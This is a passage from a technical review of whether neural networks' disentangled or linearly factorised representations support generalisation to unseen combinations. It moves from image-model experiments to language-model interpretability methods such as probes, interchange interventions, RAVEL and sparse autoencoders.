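Dimitriadis and Samothrakis built a case in which a network passes a strict held-out test without having the compositional structure the test is meant to detect. Each input is a picture of one coloured object on a black canvas and an instruction to move it left or up. Shape, colour and instruction have two values each, which gives eight combinations. The training set contains four of them, and the hardest test uses the one that shares only one factor with its closest training example, as in the c = 1 case above. An output counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

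A standard feedforward network, a convolutional network, a transformer and a slot-based model all produced no correct images on this test. A network the researchers designed for the task got 100%. Its last layer builds the output by copying whole rows and columns of the input, so they could see where every pixel came from.

The test compared each pixel's movement with the movement expected if the network had picked out the object and moved only that. Randomly shuffled pixels would score 1, and a hand-written program that moved only the object scored 0. The network moved the object's pixels correctly but scored around 0.5 on the background, because it was shifting the canvas along with the object. This makes no visible difference when the canvas is plain black. On a second task, in which the object had to rotate, the same network failed to generalise to any meaningful extent.

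This network can only copy entire rows and columns, so it could never have moved an object separately from the rest of its row or column. The experiment therefore proves that a network can reach perfect held-out accuracy without representing objects, but not that ordinary training often produces such a network. One could argue that "shift everything left" is a reusable part, because the network applies it to any shape and colour. On that view the network is compositional, but its parts are not the ones the researchers had in mind.

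The opposite case, a compositional representation with wrong outputs, needs no special architecture. Lepori and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that represents shape and colour separately but was trained on so few blue examples that it is strongly biased towards red. It may classify a blue circle as red even though its representation has the right parts. In the running example, this corresponds to the flat square with a badly placed threshold. If the readout classifies every input above −1.5 along b as red, it gets every blue input wrong, although the blue inputs are all at −1 and the red ones at +1.

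## Whether disentangled or abstract representations generalise to new combinations

Many researchers have hoped that a network which keeps factors separate will handle held-out combinations without further training. In the running example, this hope rests on simple arithmetic. If each representation is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, any three of the four representations fix the fourth:

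blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle.

The equation holds only at k = 0, so a network with the flat code would seem to need no examples of blue squares.

But the equation describes only the code. When a network receives its first blue square, the encoder has to produce the right code, and the rest of the network has to turn that code into the right output. Either step can fail, and studies with opposite conclusions have often tested different steps.

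*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) reported benefits for networks that used disentangled codes in later tasks. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero et al., 2021) points out that such benefits mainly concern sample efficiency. A network that needs fewer examples may still fail on combinations it has never seen.

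### Image models that fail on held-out combinations

Montero and colleagues tested this by removing combinations from the training data of variational autoencoders, which had to reproduce their input images. They used 3dshapes and dSprites, a set of black-and-white pictures of one flat shape that varies in kind, size, orientation and position. For dSprites, they removed combinations in two ways:

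- **Easy test:** They divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations of ranges, and removed one. The missing images were ellipses in one corner with certain sizes and orientations.
- **Hard test:** They removed every square in the right half of the picture, whatever its size, orientation or height. The training data still had squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

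All the models passed the easy test and failed the hard one, regardless of how disentangled their codes were by the DCI score. On the hard test, models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right position, while those with more disentangled codes tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that position. Passing the easy test is weak evidence of recombination, because the training data contain ellipses that differ only slightly from the missing ones.

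None of these autoencoders was perfectly disentangled, so the researchers removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values. The decoder still could not draw a square on the right, which shows that perfect disentanglement is not enough for this task.

In a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether encoders fail too. They trained networks to combine two pictures, for example by drawing the first picture with the shape from the second. This task encourages strong disentanglement, and the models they analysed typically had alignment scores above 0.95. They again left squares on the right out of the dSprites training data, and they left blue and purple pills out of the 3dshapes training data.

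The encoders put the held-out inputs in the wrong places, often on top of the codes for familiar combinations. In the running example, the codes for three inputs would be at corners of the flat square, but the code for the blue square would be near one of them instead of at the fourth corner. A disentanglement score calculated only on familiar combinations cannot detect this error.

Two further tests showed that the encoder's failure does not depend on the decoder. A network that only had to output the true factor values made the same kind of error. So did an encoder retrained with a frozen decoder that had already learned from the full dataset.

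The models succeeded when the missing combinations paired certain floor colours with certain wall colours. Floor and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each from its own part of the image. Montero and colleagues call factors interactive when they jointly determine the same pixels, as shape and position do. Two methods designed to capture more of the structure behind the data, one using discrete codes and the other symmetry groups, also failed on interactive factors.

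### Why later layers remix separate inputs

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) examine the decoder's failure in a task simple enough that they can inspect the network layer by layer. They cite Xu and colleagues (2022), who found that well-disentangled representations did not guarantee better generalisation in unsupervised learning.

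The network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a blurred spot, or "bump", at that position in an N × N image. The brightness at pixel (u, v) is

exp(−(u − x)²/2σ²) × exp(−(v − y)²/2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the bump. This is a vertical stripe at x multiplied by a horizontal stripe at y. The training set leaves out all bumps centred in a large square region, either in the middle of the image or in a corner. Every value of x and every value of y still occurs in training.

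The input is perfectly disentangled because separate units encode x and y. The researchers tried several formats, including one unit for each position and a single unit whose activity rises with the coordinate. Convolutional decoders failed in the missing region with every format, and fully connected decoders gave similar results.

Instead of one bump, the networks drew several, at familiar positions that shared the requested x or the requested y. Their output was close to a sum:

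output(x, y) ≈ output(x, average y) + output(average x, y).

The network seems to retrieve memorised images that match each coordinate and add them together. The correct image is a product of two stripes, so adding familiar bumps can't produce it.

To find where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activations change when x or y changes slightly. Let g_xx and g_yy be the squared lengths of these two changes, and g_xy their dot product. The factorisation score is

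1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

The score is 1 if the changes are perpendicular, and it can't fall below 0.5. Both this score and the accuracy of linear probes for x and y declined through the layers. The layers also heavily distorted the space of positions, especially in the region without training data.

The researchers' explanation is that the decoder has to expand a few numbers into N² pixels and fit training images that leave out a region of positions. It can do this by bending and mixing the two coordinates. Training doesn't discourage the mixing, because it causes no errors on the positions in the training set.

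Two changes restored generalisation. The first gives each value of x and each value of y its own N × N grid of numbers, the same size as the output image. One penalty pushes each grid towards the product of a single row pattern and a single column pattern, and another discourages variation along those patterns. With both penalties, the grids developed stripes, and the network could draw bumps even in a missing corner. With the grids but no penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones.

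The second change adds training images of single stripes, N vertical and N horizontal, where N is the image's width. A network trained only on stripes draws a cross when it receives a held-out pair of coordinates, because it adds the two stripes. If the training set also includes some bumps from outside the missing region, the network learns to keep only the intersection. The number of images it needs to reach 90% accuracy then grows in proportion to N, compared with N³ for a network trained only on bumps.

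Both changes lead the network to represent each coordinate as a stripe in the image before combining the two. The stripe images also make the problem easier, since they train the network to draw each factor by itself. Liang and colleagues do not claim that either method works for every kind of data.

A result from Montero and colleagues fits this account. Their model correctly encoded circles in an empty central region when it used a decoder that gives every pixel its own coordinates. Such a decoder already works in image space, so it only has to compare each pixel's position with the circle's. The same approach failed when shape could also vary and only squares were missing from the centre.

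### Inducing abstraction by pretraining

In all these experiments, the researchers tried to separate the factors and then looked for generalisation. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) instead measured parallelism, the geometric sign of abstraction, and compared it with performance on new combinations of rules. Each of the 64 tasks combined one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, for example "if both stimuli are red, press with the left index finger".

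The researchers pretrained a network with two hidden layers on tasks that used one or two rules, then tested it on all 64 three-rule tasks without further training.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on three-rule tasks (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Single rules | 31.5% |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92.2% |

All three kinds of pretraining raised the parallelism score. As the network learned single rules and pairs, its parallelism score and accuracy on three-rule tasks rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Adding single rules to pairs raised accuracy by 22 percentage points without a significant rise in parallelism, so parallelism can't fully explain the gains in accuracy.

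People did the same tasks in a brain scanner after practising four of them. They got 87.7% right on the practised tasks and 84.2% on the other 60. A network trained on four randomly chosen tasks scored 29% on the other 60 without pretraining and 87% with pretraining on pairs.

The brain scans also contained parallel codes. In the regions where parallelism was significant, the average score was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules. The codes for sensory rules were most parallel in sensory areas, those for logic rules in association areas and those for motor rules in motor areas. A network with three hidden layers had a similar order from its first layer to its last. These data show where the parallel codes are in the brain, but not whether people with higher parallelism scores handled new tasks better.

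### What perfect transfer requires

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reverse the question. They assume that readouts from a fixed code do generalise to held-out combinations, and work out what the code must then look like. They define successful generalisation by three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of factor values, there is some point in the representation space that the readouts classify as that combination.
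- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted training set classify every combination correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Their theorem covers factors with two values and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The permitted training sets can be either all sets that contain one more than half of the combinations, or all sets that consist of one combination and every combination that differs from it in exactly one factor. If the three requirements hold, each representation must be a sum of one vector per factor value (linear factorisation), and the concept directions for different factors must be perpendicular.

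With two factors, both rules for training sets amount to the same thing, which is to train on any three of the four inputs. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Gradient descent turns the shape probe towards the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. We can scale the probe so that those nearest points score +1 for squares and −1 for circles.
2. Suppose the blue circle is missing. The red circle is then the only circle in the training set, so it must be one of the nearest points, with a score of −1.
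3. Every input is the only one of its shape in some permitted set. Stability makes the probe the same for all the sets, so all squares score +1 and all circles −1, whatever their colour.
4. The probe points along the shortest line from the lone circle to the region spanned by the squares. Comparing training sets shows that this line must end at the square of the same colour. The difference between a square and a circle is therefore the same vector for red and blue, which gives linear factorisation.
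5. Changing colour leaves the shape score unchanged, so the colour direction is perpendicular to the shape probe and hence to the shape direction.

The converse also holds. If a code is linear and its directions are perpendicular, a square and a circle are closest when they differ only in shape, because any difference in colour adds distance at a right angle. For each factor, every permitted training set contains a pair that differs only in that factor, so every set leads to the same probe.

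The running example shows how much depends on stability. When the shape probe trains on three inputs, its score for the fourth, counted as positive if the classification is correct, is

(1 − 2k²) / (1 + 2k²).

| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the input in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for the same input when held out | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Divisibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
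| Transferability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stability | Yes | No | No |

On the buckled square (k = 0.5), the probe classifies every held-out input correctly, but with less confidence than if that input had been in the training set. Only the stability criterion rules this representation out. Transfer fails at k = 0.71, whereas a probe trained only on red inputs doesn't fail until k = 1. The limit is lower here because the training set also includes a blue square. Since this is the only blue training input, the probe learns to treat blue as weak evidence for "square".

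Stability is the condition that also requires the directions to be perpendicular. In the skewed square, where the colour vector is b + 0.3a, each representation is a sum of shape and colour vectors, and the probe correctly classifies whichever input is held out. But the probe's direction can change by 17 degrees depending on which input is held out. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that real systems may meet only approximately. They also construct codes that allow perfect linear classification of every combination but are far from linearly factorised.

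Divisibility alone requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as there are factors. The paper writes this as d ≥ k, where k is the number of factors, not the strength of the interaction. In a plane, for example, each two-valued factor needs a line to separate its values, and three lines create at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three factors. Factors with more values don't raise the minimum, because a representation can place all the values of one factor along a single axis.

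A stricter requirement is that every probe gives one fixed score for its own value and another for all other values. Representing k factors with n values each then requires at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For ten factors with 100 values each, that is 991 dimensions instead of ten, while one of the smaller CLIP models has only 512.

### How close pretrained models come

To measure linear factorisation in a real model, Uselis and colleagues average the representations of all inputs that share a factor value, which gives one vector for that value. They then add the vectors for each input's values and compare the sum with the input's actual representation, after centring everything on the overall mean. The score is

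R² = 1 − (squared error of the sums) / (squared distance of the representations from their mean).

In the running example, each sum misses by k, and each representation is at a squared distance of 2 + k² from the mean. Therefore

R² = 1 − k²/(2 + k²) = 2/(2 + k²),

which is 1 at k = 0, 0.89 at k = 0.5 and 0.67 at k = 1. An R² of 0.67 may look respectable, but it belongs to the tetrahedron, where shape does not transfer between colours at all.

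The researchers adjust the representations before calculating their published scores. They keep only the directions that linear probes for the factors use, because a model may encode much that is unrelated to those factors. They also rescale the remaining directions to have equal variance, so that one strong factor can't dominate the result. In one of their artificial examples, a code that contained no information about the second factor had an R² of 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

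The first adjustment can hide an interaction. In the running example, probes trained on all four inputs use only a and b, so the adjusted score is 1 for every k. The adjusted score therefore tests only the directions in the representation that the probes use.

The survey covered models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, a set of robot-arm images and a set of computer-generated animals. Their adjusted R² was 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Linear factorisation therefore explains a moderate part of the structure, but no model comes close to the ideal.

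The directions for different factors were nearly perpendicular, with average absolute cosines of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. The average for random directions in a 768-dimensional space is about 0.03, so the factors still overlap more than they would by chance.

In all three datasets, models with a higher R² also had more accurate probes on unseen combinations. The main test trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. This is an easy test. The researchers' version of dSprites has 180,000 combinations, and if the training combinations are a random 10%, about 99% of the others differ from at least one training combination in only one factor. The correlation persisted across a wide range of training fractions, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

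The correlation doesn't show that linear factorisation causes higher accuracy. The same kind of probe is used to measure accuracy and to choose the directions for R², so a poor probe could lower both. All three datasets are also fairly uniform in style, whereas a concept's direction can split into several across very different kinds of image.

### Reading a code and drawing from it

The theorem and the failures are compatible, because the experiments withheld combinations from different parts of the system.

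| Experiment | Training that lacked the combinations | Codes for held-out inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uselis and colleagues, pretrained models | Linear probe only | Partly factorised | More accurate with higher R² |
| Montero and colleagues (2022), shape with position or colour | Encoder and decoder | Misplaced | Wrong image |
| Montero and colleagues (2022), floor with wall colour | Encoder and decoder | Correct | Correct image |
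| Montero and colleagues (2021), true factor values as input | Decoder | Correct by design | Wrong image |
| Liang and colleagues, bumps only | Decoder | Correct by design | Wrong image |
| Liang and colleagues, stripes and bumps | Decoder | Correct by design | Correct image |

The converse of the theorem assumes that the code is linear and perpendicular for every combination, including the held-out ones. Misplaced codes violate that assumption, even if the code is almost perfectly disentangled on the training data. When the decoder receives the true factor values, the assumption can hold, and a linear probe could recover the position of a held-out bump. But drawing the bump requires a nonlinear function of the two coordinates, and the theorem does not cover nonlinear outputs.

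A high disentanglement score, or a high R² on familiar combinations, is not enough to predict that a network will generalise to new combinations. A stronger test would withhold the test combinations from the whole network's training, then check both where the encoder puts the new inputs and what the rest of the network does with them.

### When clues tie the factors together

A network that encodes each of the right factors correctly can still fail if it keeps their probabilities separate. Suppose someone learns that a hidden object is either a red square or a blue circle, and then that it is red. The object must be a square, but an observer who tracks shape and colour separately misses this. The first clue puts both "square" and "red" at 50%, and the second changes only the colour probabilities.

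Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, measures this loss by comparing an observer who tracks all the variables jointly with one who tracks each separately. Factorization regret is the difference between the probabilities they assign to the values of the variable that matters for the task, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the joint observer is certain that the object is a square and the other is at 50%, so the regret is one bit.

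The interaction term in the running example can carry the missing information, just as it can record which colour goes with which shape in a two-object scene. If a network represents uncertainty by averaging the codes of the remaining possibilities, the first clue gives (0, 0, k). When k = 0, this vector also represents complete uncertainty, so the clue is lost.

In Schwarcz's experiments, a network received a series of noisy observations that depended on several hidden variables together, and had to report the value of one of them. A fully trained recurrent network matched the joint observer. An echo state network, which keeps its recurrent connections random and trains only its readout, levelled off at the accuracy of the observer with separate beliefs. In a significant share of trials, both the echo state network and that observer moved away from the right answer as evidence accumulated.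 With only one hidden variable, there was no regret and the gap between the two networks disappeared.

Factorization regret measures how much a network could lose by treating the factors as independent. It is a property of the task, so it can't show whether the network's representation is disentangled.

A further experiment tested whether the network could handle new combinations of variables. For each variable, the network had to learn a set of vectors describing how that variable interacts with others. Schwarcz set aside 10% of the variables for testing. During training, at most one test variable appeared at a time, and the network never had to report that variable's value. The network could later handle pairs of test variables, but only if the training world contained enough variables. With too few, it learned how the training variables interact, but this did not transfer to the test variables.

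## Language models: linear features and tests by intervention

Most of the tests described so far start from a known list of factors. A researcher who generates images of coloured shapes can hold shape fixed and vary colour, but text has no agreed list of factors. A sentence has a topic, a tone and a grammar, it may be true or false, and it may mention any of thousands of people and places. Most combinations of these never occur in any dataset.

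A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation vector for every token. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and text plausibly involves far more factors, or features, than that. A code that represents more features than it has dimensions is in superposition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the hope is that only a few features are active on each token.

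For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the representation's dot product is 1 with that feature's vector and −½ with each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. If two are active, the dot products are ½ for each of them and −1 for the third, so the readout still picks the right features, at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel, and the representation is the same as when none is active.

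Uselis and colleagues proved that a representation needs at least as many dimensions as factors, but their proof assumes that every combination of factors must be readable. A code in superposition uses fewer dimensions by leaving combinations that rarely occur unreadable. Because it has fewer units than factors, it can't satisfy the unit definition of disentanglement, and its directions can't all be perpendicular.

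Nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence of special structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes claims that language models encode separable concepts along perpendicular directions, and the later objection that even random vectors are almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space, now called the linear representation hypothesis. The survey distinguishes a strong version, that all features are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a feature not represented as a direction was not one of the "some".

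The survey therefore proposes that every such claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. It also separates two claims that researchers often run together:

- **Formation:** a linear function of the representation predicts the feature, with an average error below a stated tolerance.
- **Use:** a specified intervention on that representation changes the model's output as a change in the feature should.

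Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which feature the researcher chooses. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. If we write ownership and whose turn it is as +1 or −1, colour is their product. In the running example, a linear probe can't read the product s·c from the flat square, and colour may be hard to read here for the same reason. A researcher who probed only for colour would have concluded that the board was not linearly encoded.

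Results also vary with the test set and the training text. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations that were common in the training text, such as country to capital, had a linear form, while rare ones, such as company to chief executive, did not.

The main proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the final layer, but in experiments the clearest linear features usually appear in the middle layers. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

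### Features that are not single directions

The survey collects several counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. Some models represent numbers along a spiral when adding them, and a recurrent network used concentric layers to encode a token's position.

A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, but, like the circular code for the grid world, it has no single direction for "one day later". A common way to estimate a concept direction is to average such steps, but here the seven steps average to exactly zero because they lead back to the start. A linear probe can still read each of the circle's two coordinates, so the feature occupies a linear subspace, but a test for a single shared direction would miss it.

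### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe can succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. To check a part-of-speech probe for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Success on these labels shows only that the probe can memorise words. The probe's selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random labels. If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, most of its accuracy could come from memorising.

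A selective probe can still detect information that the network does not use. Suppose the network in the running example must output only colour, and its readout projects z onto b. A probe along a classifies shape perfectly, but changes along a cannot affect the output. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the representation and measure the effect on the output.

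### Interchange interventions

They could add an arbitrary vector, but this might put the network into a state that no input produces. An interchange intervention copies a value from a real run instead. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, illustrate it with cities. To test whether some part of the representation encodes a city's continent, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a base input, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and save the activation vector h_b at a chosen layer and token.
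2. Run it on a source input, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and save the corresponding vector h_s.
3. Choose a subspace, and replace only that part of h_b with the same part of h_s. If π is the projection onto the subspace, the new vector is πh_s + (I − π)h_b.
4. Finish the base run from the new vector. If the subspace encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
5. Make the same replacement in a prompt about something else, such as "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

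Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace by training. It starts from random perpendicular directions and adjusts them so that swapping the part of the vectors that lies along them produces the desired answers as often as possible. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The test detects an interaction only if the researcher checks an output that depends on it. In the running example, let the base be a red circle, at (−1, 1, −k), and the source a blue square, at (1, −1, −k). Copying the coordinate along a gives (1, 1, −k). A readout that projects onto a and b now classifies the vector as a red square, so the intervention succeeds at every k. But a real red square is at (1, 1, k), so no input produces the edited vector unless k = 0. If the network also used n to compute whether the input is either a red square or a blue circle, that output would now be wrong.

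### Causal abstraction

The same procedure can test a hypothesis about how a network solves a whole task. The researcher writes a small causal model whose variables represent reasoning steps, and matches each variable to a part of the network's activations. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if setting one of its variables has the same effect on the answer as copying the matching part of the network's activations.

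*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives an example from addition. The hypothesis is that the network carries the one, as people do on paper. The base input is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Setting the carry to 0 in the small model changes its answer from 42 to 32. If copying the matching subspace makes the network answer 32 too, the hypothesis passes that trial. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two answers agree.

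The carry hypothesis did poorly. With DAS, accuracy in the best layer was 35% for Gemma 2 2B and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, got 26% with a random subspace. Another hypothesis is that the network answers multiple-choice science questions by storing the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. This did much better, scoring 88% and 84%, against 33% for a random subspace.

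The networks may not add by carrying, since the spiral codes for numbers suggest another method. The choice of scoring also affects the results. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace of their own and found a layer where the edited Gemma preferred the right one of two candidate sums 71% of the time but wrote out the expected answer only 46% of the time.

Even a high score is limited evidence that a subspace encodes a given variable. Muratore and Mathis point out that several subspaces may pass the same test, and that a subspace can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable. They use only linear maps between the network and the small model, because success is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible.

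### RAVEL: changing one attribute and sparing the rest

RAVEL turns the two checks in the Paris example into a disentanglement score. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 23 attributes in all. The Cause score is the share of interventions that change the targeted attribute to the source's value. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

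An edit that does nothing scores about 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, so its average is about 50%. An edit that perfectly transplants every attribute at once also averages 50%. Only scores above 50% are evidence that a method can change attributes separately. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer for each method.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
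| Replace the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe trained to erase the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned selection of single units | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Selection of units, trained on both scores | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS, trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Methods trained on the results of interventions did best, and DAS did better when its training also penalised changes to other attributes. The best method scored only 10 to 16 points higher than an edit that does nothing.

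Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though language could be separated from continent. Because the methods had different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from the model. It may not be a defect, since country and language are correlated in the world and country determines continent. An edit that moves Paris to Japan but keeps it in Europe describes an impossible city. Separation also improved with depth, and the Iso score for the country feature rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

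*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens to edit and which subspace to copy, based on a description of the attribute in words. On Llama 3 8B, this method averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method. But a method this flexible may inject information instead of finding what is there. If a concept has a location, it should be read from and written to the same place, yet the best version usually read from the last token of a city's name and wrote to the second-last. A version that had to treat reading and writing alike averaged 76.9%, only 0.9 points above the best earlier method.

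Muratore and Mathis give more recent figures for cities, with a random subspace as a baseline. In half of their test pairs, the question is about the edited attribute. The score is the share of correct answers in the best layer. Each cell gives the score for Gemma 2 2B first and Llama 3.1 8B second.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62%, 62% | 51%, 51% | 55%, 57% |
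| Sparse autoencoder | 72%, 72% | 56%, 57% | 59%, 57% |
| Learned selection of single units | 71%, 80% | 65%, 59% | 58%, 64% |
| Muratore and Mathis's method | 80%, 77% | 60%, 63% | 64%, 67% |
| DAS | 85%, 83% | 67%, 64% | 70%, 70% |

The baseline for continent is probably higher because two cities often share a continent, and then doing nothing gives the right answer. DAS improves on the baseline by 21 to 23 points for continent but only 13 to 16 for country and language.

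### Sparse autoencoders as disentanglers

DAS needs someone to name the attribute first. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features of a code in superposition without labels. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list h, and a decoder rebuilds x from it:

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E), x̂ = W_D·h + b_D.

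Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The second term, λ times the sum of the numbers in h, is a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Each number in h is called a latent, and its column in W_D, a unit vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that each latent represents one feature.

Like time segments or matched pairs in the identifiability results, sparsity is the extra assumption that selects one set of axes, but it can't always do so. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

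Sparsity can also select the wrong axes. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has four latents for the flat square (k = 0). One solution has latents for square, circle, red and blue, so every input activates two latents at strength 1 and the activations sum to 2. Another solution has one latent for each of the four inputs, so every input activates a single latent at strength 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second, which memorises combinations, even though the original code is perfectly disentangled.

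The number of latents limits how many combinations of factors can each have their own latent. With ten two-valued factors, one latent per combination would take 1,024 latents, while one per factor value takes 20. A larger autoencoder has room for more specific latents, and researchers find that one latent in a small autoencoder often becomes several narrower ones in a larger one, which they call feature splitting.

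Feature absorption happens when one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Let the two features be perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the autoencoder keeps them separate, a pig activates both latents, and the sum is 2. Now let the pig latent take over a share δ of the mammal direction, while the mammal latent weakens by δ whenever a pig is present. The reconstruction stays perfect, and the sum becomes

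1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. At that point the mammal latent means "mammal, except pigs". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves the general result that absorption lowers the sparsity loss for such pairs. In practice, Karvonen and colleagues explain, a latent for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

Absorption makes a latent a poor label for its concept, but reducing it does not necessarily make edits more selective. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduced both splitting and absorption but left the autoencoder's RAVEL score about the same. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose latents are trained in nested sets, did best on both absorption and RAVEL in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a RAVEL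 score of 0.62 for another design, well above the scores of its competitors at similar sparsity.

Mueller and colleagues found that choosing among an autoencoder's latents was no better than choosing among the model's original units. On the multiple-choice science questions, the latents reached 70% for the answer's position in Gemma, while the original units reached 80%.

### Different features from different runs

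If sparse autoencoders recovered the model's own features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched latents one-to-one between the two runs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

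By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion. Even across nine runs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one run.

Unshared latents could still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well when it would be active, even though its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

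Training sparse autoencoders on more data helps, but ordinary quality scores don't show how much data they need. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After five million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents strictly matched, rising to 29% after 50 million tokens.

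Ghosh and colleagues also describe later work that partly explains the disagreement. Latents that differ between runs tend to lie in small, reproducible subspaces. The subspace is then the same across runs but the axes within it differ, much as a rotated square contains the same two factors as the original. This counts against disentanglement under the unit definition, but not necessarily under the symmetry definition.

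### Transformers that factor their inputs

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, supply the missing list of factors by generating artificial text from several hidden processes. To predict the next token, a network has to track what the earlier tokens reveal about each process. Suppose there are two hidden switches, each on or off. A joint code tracks the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities add up to 1. A factored code tracks one probability per switch, which takes two numbers. When the switches' positions are certain, the four combinations are the corners of a tetrahedron in the joint code and of a square in the factored code, as in the running example at k = 1 and k = 0.

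In general, if factor n has d_n hidden dimensions, the joint code needs (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions, and the factored code needs the sum of the (d_n − 1). The factored code loses nothing if beliefs about the factors stay independent after each token. Otherwise it loses the correlations between them, like the observer in Schwarcz's analysis who tracks shape and colour separately. The factored world hypothesis is that transformers are biased towards the factored code even when it makes their predictions worse.

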